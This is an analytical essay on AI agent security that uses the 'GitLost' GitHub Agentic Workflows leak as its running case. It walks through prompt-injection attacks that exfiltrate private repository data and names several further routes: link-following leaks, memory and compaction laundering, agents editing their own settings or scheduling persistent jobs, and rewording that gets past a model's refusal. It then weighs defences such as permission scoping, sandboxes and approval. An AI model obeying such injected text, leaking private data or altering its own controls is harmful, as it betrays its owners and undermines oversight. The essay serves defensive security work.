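The attack began with an issue, posted in the public repository, that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue to someone, which started the workflow. The agent read the issue, used the workflow's access to fetch the README files of both repositories, and posted their contents as a public comment.

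The attacker never needed permission to read `testlocal`, because anyone may open an issue in most public repositories, and the workflow could both read the private repository and comment in public. This made the agent a confused deputy. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi calls the agent "a credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker cannot.

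A maintainer normally decides who handles an issue, so starting the workflow on assignment may seem to add a human check, but the automation removed that check in the test. The model was also a weak barrier, since it refused the request in one wording and complied after a small change.

### Which settings did the test use?

According to Levi, the vulnerable workflow started when someone or something assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment, and could read other public and private repositories in the organisation. This description doesn't include a minimum trust level or a value for `allowed-repos`.

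GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* states that the wide read access requires explicit authentication, so it was a choice, not a default. With that authentication in place, `allowed-repos` would have included `testlocal` by default.

It is less clear why the provenance filter didn't hide the issue. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories. If the account that posted the issue had a role in the project, the `approved` minimum would have let the issue through. Alternatively, the workflow might have used a lower minimum, or copied the issue's text into the prompt, where a filter on tool results would not apply.

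The demonstration therefore shows that a private file could reach a public comment. It is weaker evidence that a real outsider could have done this to a workflow with the default trust level, even though Levi says the attacker needs no access or credentials.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed documentation note about sharing keys between repositories. Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could get past with the right wording. That seems fair, but the product still ran a workflow with this combination of permissions.

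### The same path a year earlier

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had found a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called it an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* describes the steps. A user asks an agent to review the open issues in a public repository, and one of the issues leads the agent to read the user's private repositories. The agent then puts the private information in a public pull request.

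That August, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. Such a scan can catch a leaked password or key, but it would usually miss the contents of a private README, which tend to be ordinary text. Agentic Workflows then removed the agent's write access, which would block an undeclared pull request. This restriction didn't block GitLost, because the workflow's owner had declared comments as a permitted output.

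The October 2026 specification for safe outputs acknowledges that an agent misled by injected text may still produce content that is within the configured limits and looks legitimate but is inappropriate in context.

### What would have stopped the leak, and at what price?

Each of the three limits had a setting that could have stopped GitLost, but other settings that sound protective would have made no difference.

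| Setting | Effect on the leak | Useful work it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: minimum level `approved` | stops it if the author has no role in the project and the text comes through the gateway | answering a stranger before a maintainer has read the report |
| Venue: no comment output | stops it | any public reply, though the agent could still add labels |
| Venue: staged mode, which only previews the agent's actions | stops it unless a person then posts the private text | immediate replies |
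| Venue: network firewall | no effect, because the comment goes through GitHub | connections to unlisted sites |
| Venue: one comment per run, on the original issue | no effect, because the leak needs only that comment | follow-up comments and replies elsewhere |
| Resource scope: current repository only | stops it | checking private code to diagnose a public fault |
| Resource scope: all the organisation's repositories | no effect, because `testlocal` belongs to the same organisation | reading other organisations' code |

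The last row matters because GitHub's *Example* suggests `allowed-repos: "myorg/*"` for agents that should read only their own organisation's repositories. That setting blocks repositories outside the organisation, but it lets the agent read every private repository inside it that the token can access.

Restricting the agent to the current repository is probably the best choice for most projects. The restriction doesn't depend on who wrote the issue or whether a reviewer recognises private text, and an agent that answers strangers in public seldom needs private code. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports recommendations from Noma that address all three limits, including never treating user-controlled content as trusted instructions, restricting what the agent can post publicly and giving it the fewest permissions it needs.

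An owner who needs an agent to compare public reports with private code can split the work between two workflows. The first would read strangers' issues, open only the public repository and reply in public. The second would start after a maintainer approves a report, read the private repository and write its findings there. Public answers that depend on private code would no longer be automatic, because someone would have to copy each finding to the public repository by hand.

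### Does GitHub now control where private data goes?

GitHub wrote in its account of the provenance filter that its system "tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows". The gateway could label data from a private repository, but the label didn't stop the agent from sending that data somewhere public.

That statement was out of date by July 12, 2026. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged that day, adds a setting, `private-to-public-flows`, that lets owners opt out of default protections against moving private data into public places. The first protection, `forcePublicRepos`, overrides the workflow's setting at run time, apparently so that an agent working in a public repository can read only public ones. The second depends on the visibility of the place a server writes to. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the documentation for the gateway, likewise describes separate policies for servers the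 agent reads from and servers it writes to.

GitHub merged the change six days after Levi's post, but the gateway's specification already included the protections, so the timing doesn't show that GitLost prompted them. If the protections work as described, the agent in Noma's test would fail either to open `testlocal` or to post its contents, even if the model followed the attacker's request. The Next Web reported that GitLost had no code fix. That may be true of prompt injection itself, but code can stop private data from reaching a public comment without making the model harder to mislead.

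Some owners will want to turn the protections off. For example, a project might develop its product in a private repository and have an agent write public release notes from the changes there. The new setting can exempt a named server from the second protection, but the first would probably still keep the agent out of the private repository. To remove both, the owner has to set `private-to-public-flows: allow` and leave strict mode, which is the default, because GitHub's compiler rejects that value in strict mode.

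## How does a permission on one axis undo a limit on another?

GitHub's protections for private data allow reading private material or writing somewhere public, but restrict doing both. More general rules of this kind exist, and agents need them because a permission on one axis often widens a permission on another. For example, an agent that may read a web page also takes in any instructions its author put there.

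### Rules that forbid a combination

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining private data (resource scope), untrusted content (provenance) and external communication (venue) in one agent, as in GitLost.

The warning is mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers. When researchers found this flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor controls the combination of tools a user assembles. One tool can also supply several parts of the flaw. For example, an email tool gives the agent access to private messages and lets anyone who knows the address put text in front of the model.

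Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should run only with a person's approval or another reliable check. The properties match the three axes less neatly than the trifecta does, because changing a production database involves both B (the database) and C (the change).

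If each property is either present or absent, there are eight combinations, and the rule forbids only one. Every pair of properties is allowed, so tables of pairs can't express the rule, just as they couldn't record the single exception for Ben. The software has to check all three properties together.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns such rules into a filter on permissions. In its example, an agent searches the internet for a known software flaw and checks whether a company's training system is affected. The agent may have good reasons to access both the internet and the company's model weights, but having both would let it leak the weights. The filter is ordinary code, but a classifier derives the forbidden combinations from the company's written policy. If the classifier gets a combination wrong, the filter will enforce the error just as reliably.

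### Email-Bot in three safe versions

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new email, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and send them back. The attack fails if Email-Bot can't read email from untrusted senders, can't access private emails or can't send email to the attacker.

| Version | Restriction | Axis | What the user gives up |
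|---|---|---|---|
| BC | processes email only from trusted senders | provenance | help with mail from strangers |
| AC | has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | resource scope | help with the real inbox |
| AB | sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | venue | automatic replies to new contacts |

The AB version is probably the only one most people would want. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog's commentary on Meta's post, asks how anyone is supposed to distinguish spam from private email in the same inbox. Reading the inbox brings in both, so it is hard to remove A or B without losing most of the assistant's value.

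OpenAI made a similar choice with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. It limits outbound requests that could carry private data to an attacker, though injected text can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of it because it appears to use deterministic checks and because the route for sending data out is the easiest part to restrict without making an assistant much less useful.

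The AB version narrows C without removing it, so it depends on a good list of recipients or a careful reviewer. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers as reviewers by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which decides on permission requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands. In a separate test of auto mode by Trajectory Labs, all 720 injection attempts against three Claude models failed.

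These results suggest that an automatic check can replace a tired reviewer, which the Rule of Two allows. Willison still doubts that auto mode can stop every attack. A software package could include an instruction to download model files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package could steal the data. The instruction looks like any other setup step, so restricting what the agent can reach is still worthwhile.

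### Switching once within a session

Meta lets an agent switch from one combination of permissions to another during a session, as long as an attack can't complete the path from untrusted input through private data to an outside channel. For example, an agent might start as AC, with untrusted input and outside communication, and search the internet. The software could then disable communication and give the agent access to internal systems, which makes it AB.

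In the running example, the assistant could first read the stranger's report and search the web for the error message. The harness would then close the network and the public thread and open the private repository, so that the assistant could find the fault and write a fix for its owner to review. The harness couldn't safely reopen the public thread in that session, because the prompt would contain both the private code and the stranger's report. A public reply would need either a new session with an empty prompt or a person to check it.

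Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a stricter version for the software that issues an agent's credentials. Once a session has held a permission with one of the three properties, it keeps that property even after the permission expires. Helper agents inherit the properties, and an agent can't clear them by asking for a new session. If Π is the set of properties the session has accumulated and Q is the set that a new permission would add, the software refuses when

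{U, S, X} ⊆ Π ∪ Q

where U stands for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that is external or can change state. Extra permissions would also use up a limited budget. Their cost is multiplied by 1.5 when the session has one of the properties and by 3 when it has two.

This rule would refuse Meta's own example, because the session had U and X while it searched the internet, and opening internal data would complete the set. Although text stays in the prompt after the agent reads it, a closed channel can't carry data that arrives later, so the rule is stricter than necessary for preventing leaks. It does help if the agent used the channel while it was open to set up something that sends data afterwards, such as a scheduled job. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

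### Can an agent do harm without private data?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to calling the combination of A and C safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing anything private. A stranger could prompt an assistant with access only to the public repository to close every open issue or add a malicious line to code that many people download.

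Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B may freely change and communicate with systems, but only ones that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. The public repository is sensitive on this reading, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

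The reply answers the objection but makes B very broad. Most things worth changing are sensitive in Ayzenberg's sense, so an agent that reads strangers' text and makes useful changes will nearly always need supervision. Treating leaks and harmful changes separately, as the two policies in FIDES do, is clearer.

### Reading adds authors and destinations

An owner can decide who may message an agent, but everything the agent reads has authors too. If X is the set of people who have influenced the agent so far, reading resource r changes the set to

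X ∪ authors(r)

Adding a resource to the agent's scope widens its provenance even though the sender list stays the same.

Reading a page can also add to the addresses an agent can open. Claude's web-fetching tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which prevents the model from leaking data through addresses it writes itself. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened, and Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited this.

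Paul's page told the assistant to identify its user by browsing a directory letter by letter, with a link for each letter. The assistant remembered earlier conversations with the user and spelled out the name by following links, which the website could see. Paul had written every address in advance, so the order of the clicks revealed the private data. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

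### How memory makes a stranger's text look trusted

Text that an agent reads in one session can also return in a later one. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads outside text during one task and saves a memory based on it. In a later task, the memory looks like the user's history, a preference or a confirmed procedure.

Suppose the stranger writes in the report that this project's maintainers always attach the settings file when they answer such reports. The assistant saves this as a note on how the project handles faults. A month later, the owner asks it to answer a different report, and the assistant finds the note among its own records, where the stranger's remark now looks like the project's procedure. The note contains no command or suspicious wording, so a detector for injected instructions would probably miss it.

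Memory can also defeat the Rule of Two even when each session obeys it. For example, one session (AB) reads strangers' reports and private files but can't communicate externally, while another (BC) handles only trusted material and may post in public. If the first can write notes that the second reads, the two sessions together have all three properties.

mbgsec asks whether "change state" in Meta's rule includes the agent's own internal state. For an agent with lasting notes it should, unless the software keeps track of where each note came from. Parkinson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the software discards a session's memory when the session ends, but many people use an assistant precisely because it remembers things.

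*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, gives a more direct example from OpenClaw. An attacker's text can lead the agent to edit its memory files, `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md`, so the harmful behaviour survives a restart.

One remedy is to control writes to memory like messages to other people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes letting an agent save text only where the restrictions are at least as strict as those on the source. By default, the agent could not write to memory that other users share. GitHub's separate memory branches do something similar for levels of trust.

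### A summary in the user's place

An agent can lose track of who wrote something even without a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session goes through compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. A memory manager chooses what to save, and other software can check that choice, but a summariser has to process the whole conversation and merges the words of users, documents and attackers into one text.

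Fei and colleagues measured the effect of returning the summary as a user message. When the model that writes Progent's rules received a summary of a banking session as the latest user message, it added permissions in 21 of 30 cases and named the attacker's account in 16. When it received the same summaries as tool results, none of the 28 policies changed.

In another test, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases afterwards. Without Progent, 33 of 100 succeeded, so the defence was providing almost no protection. These runs used a small model, GPT-4o mini, as both agent and summariser. Adding a sentence to the summaries that flagged the attacker's account as a possible injection was only a partial fix. It reduced the share of policies naming the account from 61% to 39%.

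This can also happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary described the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user.

OpenAI changed Codex in October 2026 so that its automatic reviewer attributes these summaries to the assistant. The researchers rewrote summaries to include a payment the user had supposedly requested. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version never did.

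But a fix of this kind, which limits whose words count, can fail if the agent has permission to write to the files where the harness saves its sessions. In the researchers' own version of the filter, an attacker could use such a file to replay an old user message, and the filter accepted it as new. Their cryptographic tags prevented this.

### Tools that edit the rules

Some tools can change the policy itself. OpenClaw warns that its `gateway` tool can edit the agent's settings and that its `cron` tool can schedule jobs that keep running after the original conversation ends. It recommends denying both, along with the tools that start or message other sessions, to any agent that handles untrusted content.

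A scheduled job can also hide who asked for it. If the stranger's report leads the assistant to schedule a nightly check of the issue thread, the job later starts on the assistant's schedule. Unless the harness stored the job's origin, that later session can't be traced to the stranger.

OpenClaw's `gateway` tool blocks changes to the settings that determine whether commands need approval, and it lets the agent edit only a short list of settings for prompts, models and mention rules. New sensitive settings stay protected unless the developers add them to that list. This is a sensible default, but the permitted changes could still weaken a limit. An agent that switches itself to a weaker model becomes easier to mislead, and one that turns off its mention rule will respond to more messages.

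Suppose the owner writes policy P₀, and P₀ allows an action that changes the policy to P₁. If P₁ allows a further change to P₂, and so on, the agent can eventually do anything in

P₀ ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …

An owner who reviews only P₀ may approve something harmless and still give the agent a way to reach everything else.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent able to run commands can change its own rules. It proposes testing for this by trying to change the settings with the person's credential and then with the agent's. Only the first attempt should work. Project files also need care, because a harness that merges rules from every source lets a repository grant itself rights. One solution is to ignore any rule in a project file that widens permissions until the person marks the folder as trusted.

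An agent can also gain access through an ordinary approval screen. *The Agent Clicks Approve* reports that text on a web page can lead browser agents to approve access that was not specified in their task.

### What to check together, and when

Some limits work on one axis alone. If the assistant may never delete a repository, the software can refuse that call without knowing who asked. But when a permission depends on the circumstances, the software must check several facts, and the dependencies above determine which ones.

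| Before the agent | Check together | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| reads private data | the data, everyone who has influenced the session, and the channels still open | the read may complete the trifecta |
| posts or sends something | the audience, the sources of the content, and everyone who influenced the action | private data may leave |
| changes a file or system | the target and everyone who influenced the change | harm doesn't require private data |
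| writes to memory or a shared file | the authors and permitted readers of the text, and who will read it later | the text may return as trusted |
| edits settings, schedules a job or approves access | the exact change and the owner's own authenticated approval | the change affects later checks |

Software that tracks labels on data can let an agent read a private file and later block a post that contains data from it. Software without labels has to close the outside channels before the agent reads the file, because afterwards it can't determine which parts of the agent's output came from the file.

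The check also needs the session's history. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a rule that blocks an agent from reading confidential data if its most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. Taken literally, the rule stops applying as soon as the agent reads something trusted, even though the untrusted text is still in the prompt.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared checks with and without history on 12 five-step attacks and 12 ordinary coding workflows. An idealised per-task policy that judged each action separately missed four attacks because each step looked acceptable on its own. A crude lock that tracked contamination with a single yes-or-no mark refused 10 of the 12 ordinary workflows.

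The paper's own system labels data by trust and sensitivity and records what each agent contributes to the shared workspace, so one agent can't pass a secret to another through a file undetected. It stopped all 12 attacks and refused none of the ordinary workflows. With so few cases, its true miss rate could still be above 20%, but the four attacks missed when each action was checked separately are enough to show that such checks can fail.

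In the running example, a joint check would intervene when the assistant tries to open the settings file, because the stranger has influenced the session and the public thread is still open. The harness could close the thread and allow the read, but then the owner would have to post the reply. Or it could keep the thread open and refuse the read, and the assistant would have to answer without the file.

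## What do the three limits miss, and what do they cost?

A check can cover who influenced an action, where it takes effect and what it touches, and still allow something nobody asked for. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses. Suppose the finance team started the agent and it found the renewal date in the company's own records, so no outsider has influenced the payment. The agent may use the payment service, and the vendor and amount are within its limits. The combination of finance team, payment service and company account is allowed because ordinary invoices need it. The check therefore allows the renewal, even though the agent's task was to process invoices and renewing commits the company to a new contract.

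OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and with conventional software. An employee would recognise that renewing the subscription is a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because none of its rules covers a renewal. The agent may renew the subscription because it can correctly work out that keeping it helps process invoices.

### Four properties beside three limits

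*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, proposing four properties that every action must satisfy.

| Property | Question | Nearest of the three limits |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the agent still pursuing a goal the user authorised? | none |
| Action alignment | Does this particular action serve that goal? | none |
| Source authorization | Did the instructions come from an authorised source? | input provenance |
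| Data isolation | May data from this source go to this destination? | resource scope and venue together |

The renewal fails on alignment, which the three limits don't cover. A cooking assistant fails in the same way if it looks up medical records when its user only wants recipe suggestions. The assistant has permission to read the records and nobody has misled it, but the task doesn't require them.

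It is harder to tell which kind of alignment has failed. In the framework, an assistant that adds a skillet to a grocery order has drifted from its task. In a follow-up, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a nearly identical purchase, a grocery agent buying a blender, but treat the goal as intact and only the action as wrong. They concede that drawing this boundary means inferring what the agent was trying to do. The distinction matters little for a permission system, which should refuse both purchases.

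The framework's formula has a more serious problem. Let T, A, S and D stand for the four properties in the order of the table. An action is secure if

T ∧ A ∧ (S ∨ A) ∧ D

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The bracket is there so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website, whose author has no authority over it, as long as the steps serve the user's goal. But the formula already requires A, so the bracket is always true when the rest holds, and source authorization never blocks anything. Siu and colleagues give a case that needs it. A recipe page tells the assistant to pay with a particular card. Paying for the ingredients serves the task, and yet a website shouldn't choose the card. The formula would allow the payment unless the data rule happened to forbid it.

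*Position* treats indirect prompt injection as a failure of source authorization, whether or not the action serves the task. That explains why the recipe website may not supply the card, but it leaves open why the same website may set the oven temperature. IntentCap answers this better by naming a permitted source for each field, so the recipe may supply the temperature but only the user may supply the card.

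The three limits also cover things that the four properties handle poorly. The framework mainly describes one agent working for one user, and source authorization sorts sources only into authenticated and unauthenticated. The owner and the teammate in the running example are both authenticated, so it can't tell them apart. A separate graph records which sources may reach which others, so it could keep the teammate out of the calendar. But because it records only pairs of sources, it can't specify that the owner may use the calendar in the private chat but not in the team channel.

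Siu and colleagues found that the attacks in 87 papers each violated at least one of their four properties, but they don't claim that the list is complete and can't prove that an action with all four is safe. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a folder and later, for a different reason, make the folder readable by everyone. Each step could serve the task, but together they expose the file.

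### Certificates with an amount and an expiry

The certificates that Zhu and Wang propose can cover some of what the three limits miss by restricting the amount an action may involve and how long the permission lasts. If a user asks for a new entry for yesterday with the amount 23.50, the certificate permits one draft entry with that date and roughly that amount, so a call with 2350 fails. The certificate can expire at a set time, after a set number of turns or as soon as the action is complete.

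Getting the right limits into the certificate is difficult. Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models identified the type of request, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases, but got the limits on resources right in only 18% to 58%. In the full test, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request. Of these drafts, 24 went beyond what the user had asked for, and the certificate had no adequate limit to catch them.

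None of the 108 trials with ordinary tasks ended in a completed task, and 36 ended in a draft for someone to review. The certificates were probably not the main cause, because the model produced a malformed tool call in 67 of the trials. In a scripted test with correct certificates, the system completed 43% of ordinary tasks directly, the same share as without certificates, though it asked for clarification in another 14%. Current models are much stronger than the three tested and would probably make fewer formatting errors, but it is less certain that they would also set exact limits reliably.

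### Permissions that end with the subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that outlast the reason for granting them. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout option to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A contract gives the agent access to the first file from the start and lets it request the second. When the agent makes that request, a system called PORTICO issues temporary references that work only for that file and the permitted operations. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the references, and any later attempt to use them fails.

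Only trusted events can end or renew a permission, such as a test run that PORTICO launched itself or an approval from an authenticated person. The model can't keep a permission open with output claiming the permission is still needed.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Afterwards, the old permission still worked every time in the version that kept its grants and never in PORTICO, as the design implies. The more informative result is that both versions finished the task in all ten runs, so withdrawing permission didn't reduce completion there. In a supplementary test on real software projects, however, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that kept its grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early, and some models didn't ask for a new one.

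A time limit also doesn't remove text the agent has already read. That text stays in the prompt after the permission ends, so the agent can still quote it in a public reply. And a permission that ends with the invoice run would not stop a renewal during the run.

### Is purpose a fourth axis?

Purpose could become a fourth entry in each permission, alongside the principal, the venue and the resource. *Position* notes that an operator can use a list of permitted actions to check action alignment if they are willing to write down every pairing of action and task. A company with five fixed workflows could do this, but an owner who thinks of a new task for their personal assistant every hour could not.

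Purpose is also harder for software to determine than the other three. The messaging gateway can identify who sent a message, and a tool call names the tool and usually the file, but nothing in a payment request shows why the agent is making it. Adding a purpose field doesn't help much if the model fills it in, because if the model is mistaken about the purpose, the field will be wrong too.

It therefore seems better to treat purpose as a condition on each triple, and to tie it to something that ordinary code can look up. For the invoice agent, the condition could be that every payment must match an approved purchase order that nobody has paid yet. An ordinary invoice has one and the renewal doesn't, so code can refuse the renewal without judging the agent's reasons. Amount and time fit the same scheme. For an open task k, the software would allow a payment if

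(principal, venue, resource) ∈ P_k, and spent_k + amount ≤ budget_k, and now < expiry_k

where P_k is the set of triples for that task. The running total matters because a limit on single payments doesn't stop the agent from paying twice. Hagverdiyev saw this happen in a pilot, where an agent repeated a legitimate payment. Its token listed the permitted action and resource but not how many times the agent could use them.

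This works where a business already keeps the right records. A request such as "deal with the open issues" has no purchase order to check against. Whether opening the private settings file serves that request depends on what is wrong with the program. In practice, a model often makes that judgment, and Siu and colleagues warn that models may not judge consistently, especially when an attacker has written part of the text they read.

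*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how inconsistently models decide which operations need approval. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before anything dangerous, then had each model judge the same 150 cases five times. All five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The models permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates the danger for anyone with an attentive reviewer, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent might approve its own request.

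OpenAI advises using such judgements to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically, which surely include signing a contract.

### How much ordinary work do the limits block?

Hagverdiyev's paired replay submitted identical requests with broad and narrow tokens. The narrow tokens stopped all 1,649 harmful requests that had taken effect with a broad one, and blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests. After a refusal, each model got one more turn, and it continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases. However, doing nothing counted as safe, and the main experiment didn't check whether the agent finished its task. In a small follow-up on six AgentDojo tasks, the agent completed 9 of 24 ordinary runs with either token. A narrow limit can evidently interfere little with useful work when someone has already worked out exactly what the task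 needs, as Hagverdiyev had.

Santos-Grueiro tested agents on coding tasks that often turned out to require an extra file. Agents with fixed narrow limits succeeded in 21% of runs, those with temporary grants in 87%, and those with a broad fixed list of permissions in 97%. The agents with temporary grants always stayed within the contract, while those with the broad list did so in 92% of runs. Giving up ten points of success for that is reasonable in a sensitive codebase but probably not in a hobby project. The loss is also much smaller than with CaMeL's policies, which left most AgentDojo tasks unfinished in one test.

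Jing studied a whole chain of controls in which a planner drafts each action, a gate applies fixed rules, an executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested combinations of these parts with 117 disguised attacks and 54 ordinary tasks.

| Arrangement | Attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
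| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The 11.1% represents six tasks, which Jing traces to a mismatch in settings: the gate allowed writing to a temporary folder, but the sandbox blocked it. An operator who aligned the two settings could probably recover some of that work. The attack figure in the last row relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it had an effect. The overall rate was similar, but the simulation was often wrong about individual attacks.

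Fixed rules add very little delay. Hagverdiyev's token checks took about two milliseconds, and a separate policy program took 14 to 24 milliseconds. Model calls take longer. In Zhu and Wang's trials, the slowest 5% of calls took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. A person may take minutes or hours to answer. Having a model judge each action also cost Jing an average of $0.22 per decision.

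### When people approve everything

Cases that the rules can't settle usually go to a person for approval, but the evidence that people read what they approve is weak. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval. Its test with a planted dangerous command is stronger evidence, because every developer should have refused the command and only 13.6% did.

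Zhu and Wang's ordinary and hostile trials left a reviewer with 36 useful drafts and 40 unsafe ones. If reviewers refused unsafe drafts only as often as Anthropic's developers refused the planted command, they would approve about 35 of the 40. Real work contains far fewer attacks than this test did, and a reviewer may be more careful with a payment than with a shell command. Still, a system that turns every doubtful action into a draft mostly shifts the decision to a reviewer who is tired of making such decisions. Zhu and Wang list reviewer fatigue as a separate threat, because an attacker could produce plausible drafts until the reviewer stops checking them.

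Asking for approval less often should help, and so should making each request more specific. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Sign a new contract with this vendor" would get more attention than "payment within limits". The approval should also cover exactly what the reviewer saw. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could change a file's contents after getting it approved, and two of seven tests of this flaw deleted a decoy file. None of the seven tests worked on the repaired system, which compares the file with the approved version just before running it and accepts each approval only once.

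OpenAI also warns that when controls obstruct legitimate work, people turn to tools with less oversight. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since people sometimes email work files to private accounts to get around workplace controls.

### Who should write the rules?

Someone has to write detailed rules, and the studies provide little evidence of how much work that takes. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write or whether two people would write the same one. Hagverdiyev and Jing wrote their own rules for tasks they had designed, which is much easier than writing rules for someone else's workplace.

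None of these studies has people and models do the same job, but Zhu and Wang come close. On 25 tasks modelled on public benchmarks, the certificates they wrote themselves let no unjustified authority through. When models wrote the certificates for 12 of those tasks, the gateway accepted 5 unsafe drafts in 24 attack or ambiguous trials. Live models also chose the actions in the second test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Agents also completed more AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap's hand-written policies than under Progent's model-written ones, though AgentCap's authors had seen the tasks first.

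People also make mistakes when they write rules. Running the attacks exposed four defects in Jing's system that design reviews had missed, and ScopeGate's check on amounts had a similar bug. Someone therefore has to test a hand-written policy by running attacks against it, in addition to writing it.

A sensible way to divide the work is for people to write a few templates, a model to choose one and fill in the details, and code to check those details against the user's request. Santos-Grueiro used eight templates to reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures on tasks held back when the templates were designed. Templates would suit a company with recurring work but would help less with requests that nobody foresaw.

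### The case for a locked room

An operator can avoid much of this by putting the agent somewhere it can do little harm. A sandbox works the same way regardless of who wrote an instruction or why the agent follows it, and it also blocks actions that the author of the rules never thought of. In Jing's study, adding a sandbox cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%, with everything else unchanged. Jing also ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack was blocked only when the sandbox was off.

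Isolation protects least where the agent is allowed to work. Of the five attacks that had an effect on Jing's real sandbox, three deleted files in the agent's own workspace. Another deleted a file on a different drive, which was a gap in the sandbox. Santos-Grueiro placed tempting but forbidden files within reach of coding agents, and agents in an ordinary sandbox broke their contracts in 86% of runs. PORTICO's agents never did, as expected when the same contract both restricts the agent and scores it. But on 14 tasks from real software projects, no agent broke its contract under any arrangement, including full access, so detailed rules made no difference to safety there.

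So it makes sense to start with isolation and write detailed rules only for actions that have to cross the boundary. The invoice agent could read invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare a list of payments without having the credentials to make them. The renewal would appear on the list as an item with no purchase order. Someone in finance would have to release the payments each day, and would need to read that item before doing so.
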